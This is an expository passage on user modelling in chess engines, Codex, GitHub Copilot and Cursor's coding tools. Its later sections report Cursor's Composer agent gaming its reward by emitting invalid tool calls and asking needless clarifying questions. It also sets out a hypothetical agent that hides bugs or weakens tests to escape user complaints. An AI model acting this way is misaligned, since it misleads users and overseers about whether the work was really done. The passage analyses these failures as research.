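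The average losses per move fit this account. The expector's moves lowered its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But the expector's junior lost 3.37 points per move, while the identical junior on Leela's team lost 4.21. The 0.84-point difference between the juniors more than made up for the expector's own 0.21-point disadvantage.

Putting the information in the core made the attuned agent measurably weaker at ordinary chess. The agent had learned from Maia's moves as well as Leela's. When the researchers left Maia's moves out of its training, it scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess instead of 12.5%, but only 52% in the tag game instead of 55%. The comparison is imperfect because the version without Maia's moves also trained on more games, but the trade-off is in the expected direction.

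### From an imitation partner to real players

The weak partner in all of these games was an engine, and the expector could consult an exact copy of it, which isn't possible with a human partner. Hamade and colleagues also replaced the weak partner with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, while the expector was still set up for Maia. Its score fell to 44% because it had adapted to Maia's style of play rather than to weakness in general.

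In another test, the juniors imitated 23 individual Lichess players, while the expector used the general Maia model closest in rating. Its median score was 53.3%, so even a rough model of the partner helped. Replacing the general model with a model of the individual player raised the score from 57% to 68% for a player rated 1650, and from 53% to 66.5% for one rated 1950. A company selling a chess partner would therefore have a good reason to collect its customers' games.

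Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test with people in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. Their program recommends the move with the best expected result if the player then plays as usual, which it estimates with a model trained on 256 million positions from human games. In simulations with one recommendation per game, its advice beat Stockfish's by over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for players rated 2400.

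Detecting gains that small would take tens of thousands of games, so the researchers chose positions in which their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. Twenty people played 600 games from these positions. For players rated under 2000, the program's moves led to significantly better results than Stockfish's. For the strongest players there was no difference, although the model had predicted one. The players took over after the recommended move had been made, so the experiment tested the quality of the advice but not whether players would have followed it. Choosing these positions also made the benefit look larger than it would be in an average game.

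In their simulations of whole games, advice based on the user model remained better than Stockfish's for an 800-rated player even when the program chose up to half of the moves. For a 2400-rated player, it was better only up to about one move in twenty. Beyond that, Stockfish's advice won more games. A user model therefore helps most when a weak player makes most of the decisions.

### Putting a strategy into words

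None of these partners explains its moves. A player who wants an explanation can read an engine's search tree, which is accurate but exhausting, or learn a concept such as "fork", which is easy to understand but is not enough to choose a move. Cui, Ling and Ng looked for a form of explanation between these two.

The system starts with a chess puzzle. Stockfish finds the solver's best move, the opponent's three strongest replies, the best answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the puzzle. A language model receives this tree and writes a short description of the strategy. Optionally, the model then criticizes and rewrites its description, up to three times. Stockfish does not change, so this is a language layer in the strict sense.

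Earlier researchers often judged chess commentary by its resemblance to human commentary or by asking another language model to grade it. Cui and colleagues instead gave the description to a player and measured whether the player did better. They used Stockfish to evaluate the final position and converted its evaluation into a winning probability. To test replies outside the expected line, they tried up to three moves at each of the opponent's turns and continued with the one the player handled worst. A description that covers only the expected line will do badly on this test.

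The first players were language models. On 100 puzzles, OpenAI's o3 (2025) scored 0.622 without help, 0.813 with a description it had written itself, and 0.851 with the raw tree. Perfect play would have scored 0.877. The description gave o3 about five-sixths of the benefit of the tree. The researchers call putting strategy into words "beneficial but lossy". A list of the concepts, with no moves, did not help o3.

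After o3 revised its descriptions, they worked as well as the tree, so the loss was avoidable. When a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, revised its own descriptions, o3's score with them fell from 0.795 to 0.678 because the revisions added long and often mistaken analysis. Descriptions also grow much more slowly than the tree as replies are added. With six replies per turn, some trees no longer fitted into o3's input. The drawbacks of connecting an engine to a language model only through text come up again with Wolfram|Alpha and weather models.

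Thirty university students solved puzzles from a children's book on tactics. They averaged 0.437 without help, 0.531 with the book's solutions and 0.513 with machine-written descriptions, out of a possible 0.722. When the opponent played only the strongest replies, students scored higher with the machine's descriptions than with the book's solutions, 0.604 against 0.573. The descriptions seem to have conveyed the main line well but prepared students less well for other replies. Scores differed much less between the two kinds of text than between students, so this ranking is tentative.

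For one puzzle, the book explains in a single sentence that White gives up the queen and wins it back with a knight fork, ending a piece ahead. The machine's version goes through three possible replies and wrongly calls the knight that White captures a pawn. A student can catch that mistake by looking at the board and can still consult the engine's tree to settle any doubt.

The system gives every reader the same description, but how much it helped depended on the reader, as with MYCIN's explanations. The stronger and weaker language models gained by different amounts. o3 gained more from machine-written text than from the book's in the main test with the book's puzzles, while the students gained more from the book's.

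### Separate programs for separate demands

The strongest engines did not become models of people, despite the demand for humanlike opponents, playable advice and explanations. *Chessformer* provides the clearest evidence, because it uses one network design both to model human players and to strengthen an engine. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on human games from Lichess and a separate network on Leela's self-play games. The second network made Leela over 100 rating points stronger than an earlier type of network had, and versions of Leela with this design then beat Stockfish to win several computer tournaments. The two networks share a design but have different training data and learned weights, so improving the model of human players did not weaken the engine.

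Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals, which is true of the blueprint. But the goals did conflict within single agents in Hamade and colleagues' games, where every senior that worked well with Maia was much weaker than Leela when the senior played alone.

Even a product that needs to know both how people play and which moves are strong can use a separate system for each. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines Maia-3 and Stockfish, both unchanged, to predict the moves of elite players, who calculate more deeply than Maia-3 can imitate. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves that a person might play, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small third network adjusts the probabilities. For fast games by players rated over 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Because the third network uses only standard engine output, a user can replace Stockfish with another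 engine without retraining.

Chess makes it unusually easy to separate the engine from its human-facing features. The rules define success, so an engine can improve without anyone judging its moves, and a standard protocol lets other programs query it. The economics also helped, because Stockfish, Leela and Lichess are free, open-source projects whose developers could leave the engine alone while other people built humanlike opponents and explanations. A company that depends on selling one product to as many customers as possible has more reason to put technical and human-facing abilities into the same model.

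## From code model to chat assistant: Codex and GitHub Copilot

In 2021, the practical way to build a program that writes code was to train it on code that people had written. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share their projects, held a great deal of it. OpenAI trained a model called Codex on that code, and GitHub put Codex into an editing tool called Copilot. Copilot at first finished people's lines of code, and by the end of 2023 it could also hold conversations with them.

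### People in the training data

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex. (The coding agent to which OpenAI gave the same name in 2025 is a different product.) OpenAI further trained GPT-3, a general model, on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public projects. To test Codex, the researchers wrote 164 programming problems by hand, since GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. Each problem describes a function in English, and automatic tests check whether the code works. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none.

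These tests are close to an independent check, because a function that returns the wrong number fails them no matter how convincing it looks. Explanations were harder to check. When the researchers trained a version of Codex to describe existing code in English, they had to grade 1,640 descriptions by hand. Some, such as "I just found this function online," plainly imitated programmers.

Codex therefore had information about people from two sources: GPT-3's general text, and the comments, habits and mistakes in the code itself. Chen and colleagues had expected GPT-3's command of English to help with programming, but models that started from GPT-3 were no better at code than models trained from scratch. They did learn faster, so the team kept using GPT-3. Whatever Codex inherited from GPT-3 about people was therefore a result of saving computing time, not of customer demand.

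### Bugs that lead to more bugs

Chen and colleagues took 30 of their problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. They then gave Codex three solved problems followed by a new one. Codex wrote worse code when the three solutions contained bugs than when they were correct, even though they were unrelated to the new problem. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

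Codex had learned to predict how a file continues, and an invented example shows why a good predictor would write more bugs after seeing buggy code. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and put a bug in 10% of their functions, while the other half are careless and put one in 60%. The chance of a bug in an unknown programmer's next function is 35%. After three correct functions, the programmer is probably careful, and the chance falls to 14%. After three buggy ones, the programmer is almost certainly careless, and it rises to 60%. A model that reproduces these frequencies will write more bugs for a user who has already made some, even if it could have written the function correctly.

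This is a rudimentary human model, since it predicts what a certain kind of person will write. Maia similarly predicts human chess moves, including blunders, but it receives the player's rating as an input, while Codex would have to infer the programmer's skill from the code.

Chen and colleagues classed the behaviour as *misalignment*. They define a model as misaligned if it produces an output other than the one the user would prefer, despite being capable of producing the preferred output and identifying which one the user wants. They also considered whether buggy examples worsen the model's output because they are unusual input, but thought this unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub contains a lot of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs.

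"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also reported that the gap between Codex's performance when prompted with good examples and with bad ones grew with model size, and warned that the problem would probably get worse as models improved. The growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the smallest Codex solved only 2% of the problems under ordinary conditions and so had very little room to do worse.

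Codex may instead have inferred something about the task and nothing about the author, since three functions that don't do what their descriptions ask are evidence that code and descriptions in this file need not match. Or it may have learned only that bad code tends to follow bad code. The experiment can't distinguish either explanation from an estimate of the author's skill.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) later tested models with the bug inside the function they had to finish. The researchers replaced an operator with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus, and kept only changes that made the program fail. The models did badly, but this does not settle the matter either, because a model can fail the test just by building sensibly on a faulty line.

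As remedies, Chen and colleagues suggested removing buggy code from the training data, labelling code by quality and asking the model for the best, or training the model on people's judgements of its output. The last remedy adds a different kind of information about people, but the researchers warned that a highly capable but misaligned model trained on user approval might write harmful code that "looks good to the user even on careful inspection".

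### A chat assistant made with a prompt

GitHub released a preview of Copilot on June 29, 2021. It suggested the next line or a whole function as the programmer typed, and GitHub (2021) advertised that it "adapts to the way you write code". A year later Copilot went on general sale at $10 a month. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022), GitHub said it had put Copilot inside the editor to avoid interrupting programmers' work.

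Programmers who knew what they wanted could accept a short suggestion and move on. Those who were less sure had nobody to ask, so some used the autocomplete box as a chat window. *The Programmer's Assistant* (Ross, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which programmers typed a comment into their code to see what Copilot would do, reworded the comment, tried again, and finally deleted it.

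Ross and colleagues at IBM wanted to know whether a proper conversation would be better. They showed potential users mock-ups of an editor with a chatbot. The reactions were uniformly negative, because people remembered frustrating older chatbots, but the team built a prototype anyway.

Ross, Muller and colleagues (2023) turned Codex into a conversational assistant without retraining it. They wrote a sample dialogue between a programmer and a polite, humble assistant called Socrates, added the user's question and prompted Codex to continue the transcript. The program sent the transcript again with each new message so that Codex could take account of what had come before. It also had to specify where Codex should stop, because otherwise Codex might have gone on to write the user's next question. Codex was sold for completing code, but it could evidently predict both sides of a conversation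 before anyone had trained it to chat. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* describes how the team revised the sample dialogue until the assistant behaved as intended.

Forty-two IBM employees, most of them software engineers or researchers, tried the prototype on four Python exercises. They rated their expectations beforehand and their experience afterwards on a four-point scale covering ease of use, quality and enjoyment. The average rose from 3.0 to 3.6, and 32 participants gave higher ratings afterwards. The group rated the assistant's value at 8.6 out of 10. The researchers judged that it answered 80% of 910 requests correctly and in full.

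The participants particularly valued being able to ask follow-up questions. In the survey, 83% called this ability at least somewhat important, and 69% said they would have found the assistant less valuable if it had worked more like a web search. In the logs, 42% of requests made sense only in light of something said earlier.

They also asked for features that the prototype lacked. More than three-quarters wanted it to offer suggestions without waiting for a question, which the team had avoided after other prospective users worried about interruptions. Some wanted to know where its answers came from, and 79% wanted more buttons for common jobs, such as explaining a piece of code, which would need no conversation.

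Most participants saw the assistant as a tool rather than a colleague, but nearly half made at least one social remark to it, such as a greeting or thanks. One told it, "I hope to see you on air soon, Socrates!"

The study is better evidence that people liked the whole product than that they liked the conversation, because participants compared the prototype with their own low expectations and no group used the same model without the chat. Participants were volunteers who typically spent about an hour with the prototype. They could not run code in its editor, so they had to judge answers by reading them. Some accepted code that was clearly wrong or incomplete, despite Socrates's tentative manner.

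The prototype's only information about a user was the transcript, and it dropped the oldest exchanges when the transcript became too long. Ross and colleagues proposed giving such assistants a user model for each programmer, so that an expert would get shorter explanations than a beginner. Wallis and Shortliffe had done much the same in medicine by rating the user's expertise from 1 to 10.

### The code model behind ChatGPT

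OpenAI soon trained its models to follow instructions and converse without such a prompt, starting from a model it offered for writing code. It described how the models descended from one another in "Model index for researchers", a documentation page it has since taken down. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws on that page for the order shown in the table. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) gives the same order for the first three models. The last column comes from a test by Ye and colleagues.

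| Model | Built on | Further training | Reviewers' opinions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3, by a route OpenAI did not specify | Natural language and code | 97.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Answers that people wrote or gave top marks | 85.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning from people's comparisons of answers | 85.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (the ChatGPT model) | text-davinci-003 | Optimization for chat | 90.8% |

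According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation does not specify how the training of the GPT-3.5 series, which begins with code-davinci-002, differed from that of GPT-3. They also could not determine which tasks the later fine-tuning covered. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it said only that it had fine-tuned the chatbot from an unnamed model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022.

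The model code-davinci-002 was trained on natural language as well as billions of lines of code, and AIwire (2022) reports that OpenAI described the whole series as trained on a blend of text and code. It would therefore also be misleading to describe ChatGPT as a pure code model that later learned English.

The last column of the table helps separate what these models learned in *pretraining*, the initial training to predict text, from what they learned when OpenAI trained them to deal with users. Each model read laptop reviews and had to identify the writer's opinion of a particular feature. Given three worked examples, code-davinci-002 did best, although it had not yet been trained on people's instructions or ratings. Ye and colleagues tested it on only 100 samples, so the size of its lead is uncertain, but the ability to recognize a reviewer's opinion evidently came from pretraining.

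Later training made the models easier to use. The original GPT-3 often gave no usable answer unless the prompt ended with a cue such as "Answer", but its successors did not need one. Ye and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback mainly made the responses more humanlike and did little to improve performance on language tasks.

That training also added information about what people approve of. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a separate network that scores answers. Finally, the company used reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT to produce answers that scored well. The reward model is a human model in the strict sense, because it is trained to predict which answer a person will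 prefer.

OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred "longer answers that look more comprehensive". It also said that training on their preferences had no source of truth. The wordiness is a mild example of what Kumar and Garrabrant had worried about, a system that fits its output to its reviewers' approval.

### GitHub adds chat to Copilot

The first sample conversation in OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT was about a bug in someone's code. Less than four months later, on March 22, 2023, GitHub (2023) announced that Copilot would get chat and voice interfaces. GitHub promised an experience like ChatGPT's inside the editor and said it was adopting GPT-4, OpenAI's new general model, "for a more personalized developer experience".

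Business customers could try Copilot Chat from July 2023 and individuals from September. GitHub announced at its annual conference in November that Chat would become generally available (*Universe 2023*, 2023), and released it on December 29. Chat came with every Copilot plan at no extra charge.

When GitHub opened the test to individuals, it gave several reasons for adding chat. Programmers could get answers without leaving the editor and losing concentration. They could ask for explanations of unfamiliar code, troubleshoot bugs and learn new programming languages. Chat would also widen the market beyond professional programmers. GitHub called natural language "a new universal programming language" and gave the examples of a young developer in Brazil running a first test and a professor in Germany who needs help documenting data.

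These reasons come from the company selling the product, and the announcement has no figures on how many customers had asked for chat. But the reasons match what the IBM participants liked, and the improvised conversations in code comments suggest that some demand existed before the product.

GitHub's December announcement includes examples from its own staff. One employee used chat to translate an application from JavaScript to Java and then C#, and another used it to look up commands. A third, hoping to amuse a teenage son, asked it to talk like a pirate while explaining Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside software a project relies on. A narrow code-completion tool could not have answered that request, but a general model can at no additional cost to the maker.

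GitHub kept the autocomplete and added the chat beside it. GPT-4 wrote both the code and the explanation in the chat, rather than serving as a language layer on top of Codex. A user who doubted the explanation could test the code but, unlike a chess player, had no separate engine to consult. GitHub's current documentation describes the models behind Copilot Chat as trained on a large body of public text and code, so the product still relies on general models.

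GitHub also described the chat as "personalized to each developer and their unique coding practices", but did not explain how. A general model can adapt its answers to the open files and the conversation so far, even if its maker never builds a model of the user. In the same month, GitHub (2023) set out a plan for tools that would be conversational by default and adapted to the individual, the project, the team and the wider community. By then it had also begun to learn from which suggestions programmers accepted.

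### What a chat model infers about its user

Outside researchers can inspect the internal activity of open chat models, but not that of GPT-4. Chen and colleagues' dashboard used probes to predict user attributes from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes' accuracy did not establish that the chatbot had a user model, because the users' own words revealed the same attributes.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* also reports a more informative experiment, in which the researchers changed the chatbot's internal activity while it was writing, pushing it in the direction their probes associated with, say, a wealthy or a poor user. They asked 30 questions for each of four attributes (age, gender, education and socioeconomic status) and had GPT-4 guess which of two answers went with which kind of user. It guessed right for at least 28 of the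 30 questions on every attribute. In one case, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed no direct flights were available after the researchers pushed it towards a poorer user.

The directions that the probes found affect the answers, which a classifier of words cannot show. But a strong push towards "wealthy" might only bring up topics associated with wealth, without changing any estimate of who is asking. The chatbot's behaviour without a push is more informative. When one man asked for outfit advice without mentioning his gender, the dashboard showed him as female and the chatbot suggested dresses. The researchers saw several such cases, in which the probe misidentified the user but matched how the chatbot was treating them.

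Nineteen people used the dashboard, and after six turns of conversation its guesses about their age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have been more accurate, at over 80%, because all the participants had degrees, nearly all were young adults and 11 were women.

The participants could also change the settings and ask again. One noticed that answers became much shorter at a lower level of education or status, and three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. If a coding assistant behaves the same way, two programmers with the same problem could get different technical help because of how they write.

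Chen and colleagues studied only the chat version of Llama 2, so their results can't show whether its inferences about users came from pretraining or chat training. Codex's response to buggy code makes pretraining a plausible source, because an estimate of who someone is makes it easier to predict what they will write next. Meta also released the pretrained version of Llama 2, so running the same probes and interventions on both versions would show whether chat training created the inferences or only changed how the model uses them.

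## Code completion trained on what programmers accept

When a programmer pauses, Copilot's autocomplete suggests code unprompted, in grey text after the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. Over two weeks, 535 Microsoft employees using the August 2022 version accepted only about one in five suggestions. Each rejected suggestion was a small interruption, so the makers of such tools had a practical reason to predict which suggestions a programmer would want, and they could use data from their users' keystrokes to do it.

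An *acceptance model* predicts whether a user will accept a suggestion if it is shown. This makes it a user model, but a product team can build one thinking of it only as a filter for bad suggestions.

### Deciding when to interrupt

Copilot had a filter of this kind by 2022. In *copilot internals*, Thakkar describes taking apart the Copilot software that runs on the user's computer. The filter was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It had 11 features, including the programming language, whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. An opening parenthesis raised the score and a closing one lowered it, presumably because code that ends in a closing parenthesis is more often finished. If the score was under 0.15, Copilot did not send a request to the code model,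 so the programmer saw no suggestion.

GitHub had not said what the score was meant to predict, though acceptance is the obvious guess. Few of the features concerned the programmer. Anyone who opened the installed file could read all the weights. Thakkar also found that Copilot checked whether accepted code was still there after 15 and 30 seconds, and after two, five and ten minutes, since people often accept a suggestion and then delete or rewrite it.

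The data from the 535 employees come from *When to Show a Suggestion* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which also works out when a suggestion is worth showing. The programmer spends time *V* waiting for the suggestion and checking it. If they accept it, they then spend *E* editing it, and if not, they spend *W* writing the code by hand. Showing the suggestion saves time on average only if the probability of acceptance, *p*, is greater than *V* / (*W* − *E*). With invented figures of 5 seconds for *V*, 10 for *E* and 30 for *W*, the threshold is 5 / (30 − 10), or 25%.

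The researchers could not estimate these times. Their best predictor of how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation. They could estimate *p*, so they based the filter on it alone.

Copilot filters suggestions in two stages. The first model runs before a suggestion is generated, using the code so far and the programmer's recent behaviour. If the programmer has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row, for example, this model's confidence can be high enough for Copilot to stop there, which saves the computation needed to generate another. Otherwise Copilot generates a suggestion, and a second model determines whether to show it.

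The second model correctly predicted 81.1% of decisions by programmers it had not learned from, but always predicting rejection would have been right nearly 80% of the time. A fairer measure is how often the model scores an accepted suggestion higher than a rejected one. It did so 78% of the time, and 79.5% when it also had the programmer's identity and could learn from that person's other sessions. The figure fell to 63.1% when the model had no information about the suggestion itself.

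In a replay of old sessions, the filter hid 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It made about half of these decisions before Copilot would have generated anything. A more aggressive setting hid 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Because programmers had accepted only 22.5% of all suggestions, this setting would have hidden about one in five of the suggestions they had accepted. GitHub built a minimal version of the method into a later release of Copilot after seeing early results.

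Mozannar and colleagues also showed that a filter could work better with more information about the programmer. In an earlier study, 21 programmers had watched their own sessions and labelled what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking about the code or looking something up. Adding these labels to a model raised the share of the programmers' decisions it predicted correctly from 61.9% to 83.6%. This information can't be read from keystrokes, so a company that wants a better filter has a reason to collect other data as well.

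### Why acceptance makes a poor reward

A filter only decides whether to show a suggestion. The next step is to use predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show, or to train the code model itself. Mozannar and colleagues warned that using acceptance as the *reward*, the number that reinforcement learning trains a system to increase, could make suggestions worse, even though it looks like a natural choice.

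Suppose each line of a seven-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being what the programmer wants. The programmer will want all seven lines only 48% of the time. A system rewarded for acceptance should therefore offer just the first line, even though seven correct lines would save far more work.

To test this, they took the 164 problems that OpenAI had written to evaluate Codex, cut each correct solution off at every possible point, and had an acceptance model choose among the fragments. Ideally it would choose the complete solution. When at least the first line of the solution was in place, the model chose a fragment from the first fifth of what remained for over 60 problems, and for at least 40 it chose a single token, roughly a word or symbol. This did not happen when the model was given only the problem's description. The acceptance model was trained only on Copilot's own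 suggestions, which may have been short already, so the experiment supports the warning but does not prove that training on acceptance would have this effect.

GitHub later reported much the same problem with Copilot. According to *The road to better completions*, the company had optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began to also count accepted characters that stayed in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then overcorrected and padded its code with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

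### Cursor puts the filter inside the model

Cursor is a code editor that competes with Copilot. Its autocomplete, Tab, predicts the programmer's next action and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that they considered building a separate acceptance model like Copilot's, but instead trained Tab itself not to produce unwanted suggestions.

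In Cursor's simplified version of the method, Tab receives a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. Tab should therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. For example, the expected reward is −0.05 at *p* = 0.2 and 0.15 at *p* = 0.4. Cursor can move this threshold by changing the two rewards. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

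Training makes outputs more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. The method requires data on how users react to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to them. At the time, each round of release and data collection took one and a half to two hours.

On September 12, 2025, Cursor announced that the new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Users therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. GitHub published similar figures for *next edit suggestions*, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code. The table compares each release with the version it replaced, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

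| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release produced many more suggestions that people wanted. The other three improved mainly by withholding more of the unwanted ones. These counts treat a one-word completion and a long edit alike, so they may miss other improvements.

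Jackson and colleagues remark that Tab "presumably" learns to represent the probability that a suggestion will be accepted, or at least whether it exceeds 25%. They leave this to the training process, and Cursor's design has no explicit user model. The remark is a guess, and Tab could earn much of its reward just by estimating how predictable the code is. Still, the reward depends on how the user responds, so Tab benefits from learning to use anything in the code or the user's recent actions that helps predict that response.

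This change makes the system harder to inspect. Copilot's early filter was a short list of weights in a file, which could have been deleted without changing the code model. In Tab, any such information is spread through the same network that writes the code. And because that network has trained on user acceptance, acceptance is no longer an independent check on the code.

### Personal habits

Acceptance depends on the person as well as the code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied about 66,000 suggestions that a large technology company's coding tool made to 113 developers over six months. Developers who had recently accepted a high proportion of suggestions were likely to accept the next one, and suggestions were accepted more often when more time had passed since the previous one. The researchers used such patterns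 to build a personalized filter. They tested it on equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where random guessing would be right half the time. The personalized filter was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the company's existing filter.

The filter's 12 inputs cover the developer's history, the project's history and the editor version, but not the suggestion being evaluated. The editor version was the best single predictor, which the company attributes to its code model falling behind as programming libraries changed. Accuracy fell to 85.3% without the developer's habits and to 82.6% without the editor version.

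These results are surprisingly strong, given that Mozannar and colleagues' first-stage model did poorly without seeing the suggestion. The editor version may partly identify particular people or periods in one company's records, so the filter might do worse elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues favour keeping such a filter separate from the code model, because a small filter can be retrained often with little compute. A separate filter also keeps the information about individuals where someone can find and remove it.

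Some programmers told GitHub that its edit suggestions were too eager, while others wanted more of them, sooner. In 2025 GitHub said it was exploring a version that would become more aggressive or more restrained according to how each developer responded. By December 2026, when Visual Studio Code published its *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model*, users of Microsoft's editor could choose how proactively Copilot makes suggestions. This is simpler because users state their preference directly and it doesn't have to be inferred.

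### Specialised models that still learn from people

GitHub's chat assistant runs on general models, but GitHub found that they were not good enough at autocomplete. Autocomplete usually has to insert code between existing lines, and according to GitHub, chat models tended to put the new code in the wrong place, repeat what came before the cursor or overwrite what came after it. The company instead trained a specialised model on nearly 10 million code repositories in more than 600 programming languages. Its accepted suggestions left 20% more characters in the final code than its predecessor's, and it responded 35% faster.

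Speed was the other obstacle. For next edit suggestions, GitHub tried general models of several sizes. The small ones were fast but gave poor suggestions, and the large ones were accurate but too slow to keep up with someone typing, so GitHub trained its own model here too.

Code completion is evidence that customers do not always push a technical product towards a general model. A programmer wants the next few lines within a fraction of a second, and does not need the model to discuss history as well. But a model with a narrow task can still contain a lot of information about people. GitHub first trained its edit model on *pull requests*, which are finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model was too cautious, tended not to edit unfinished code, and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests do not record the order in which programmers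 make changes, the edits they abandon or the moments when they do not want a suggestion. GitHub therefore recorded volunteers at work in their editors, and a model trained on those recordings was the first to outperform the general ones. It had to learn how programmers behave because its task was to predict what they would do next.

GitHub also used reinforcement learning, relying on a large reasoning model rather than users' reactions for this step. The model graded suggestions by written criteria, including how easy the change was to read on screen. These criteria are easier to inspect than a million keystrokes, but they still describe what programmers like.

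Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) describes how a single model replaced three specialised ones, which had handled completions, nearby edits and distant edits. The chat assistant remains separate. Some of the new model's training examples came from the old completions model, so it may have inherited tendencies that the old model learned from programmers' reactions. The new model showed less of the unobtrusive grey text than the old models did, yet user satisfaction rose, which is another reason to doubt that any single count of suggestions measures what people want.

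### Training an agent on its users' reactions

By March 2026, Cursor was also training its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers usually train agents in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce the user's computer well, but the user is much harder to imitate. Researchers have built models to play the user, but these make errors of their own. Cursor avoids this problem by training Composer on responses from real users, and can release a new version every five hours.

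In a comparison on live traffic, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The improvements are small, but a company that can repeat the process several times a day may accumulate many.

Composer also learned two ways to increase its reward without doing better work. One used *tool calls*, the structured requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to emit one when it was likely to fail a task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

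Composer's second trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so code it did not write could not lower its score. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

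Neither trick required much information about people. The first exploited how Cursor collected its data, and the second a gap in its scoring. They are evidence that this kind of training quickly exposes gaps, not that Composer had learned to manipulate its users.

### Tricks that users would miss

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users creates more opportunities for such tricks, but argue that they are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will react badly if they can't, so each trick effectively becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

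The argument works for faults that users notice, since someone who asks for a login page and gets a broken one will complain. But Cursor says it found the needless questions through monitoring, not complaints. That makes sense, because each user saw only one or two questions, which might have been reasonable, while the company could see the pattern across all users.

Other faults would be harder to see. An agent could make a failing test pass by weakening the test, hide an error by returning a default value, leave a security hole, or copy the same code into five places and make the next year's maintenance harder. Cursor says that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, when the program would still appear to work. The user would keep the edit and send no dissatisfied message, so the edit would count as a success on both measures of users' reactions in Cursor's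 comparison.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent cannot fix a bug and can either admit this or hide the symptom. Its reward is −1 if the user complains within an hour and +1 otherwise. If 60% of users complain when the agent admits failure, honesty earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If only 10% notice the hidden symptom and complain in time, hiding it earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training would favor honesty only if more than 60% of users caught the hidden symptom within the hour. An agent could earn even more by using information about users to tell careful ones from careless ones and hiding symptoms only from the careless.

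There is no evidence that Composer does any of this, but users are getting more code to check. Tech Times' *Cursor's 18-Month Data Shows Vibe Coding's Real State* (2026) reports that, in Cursor's data, the average pull request grew two and a half times longer in a year. Cursor expects agents to work for hours between messages and thinks feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. This will probably make users better at noticing that a result is wrong, but not at noticing a weak test in the middle of it.

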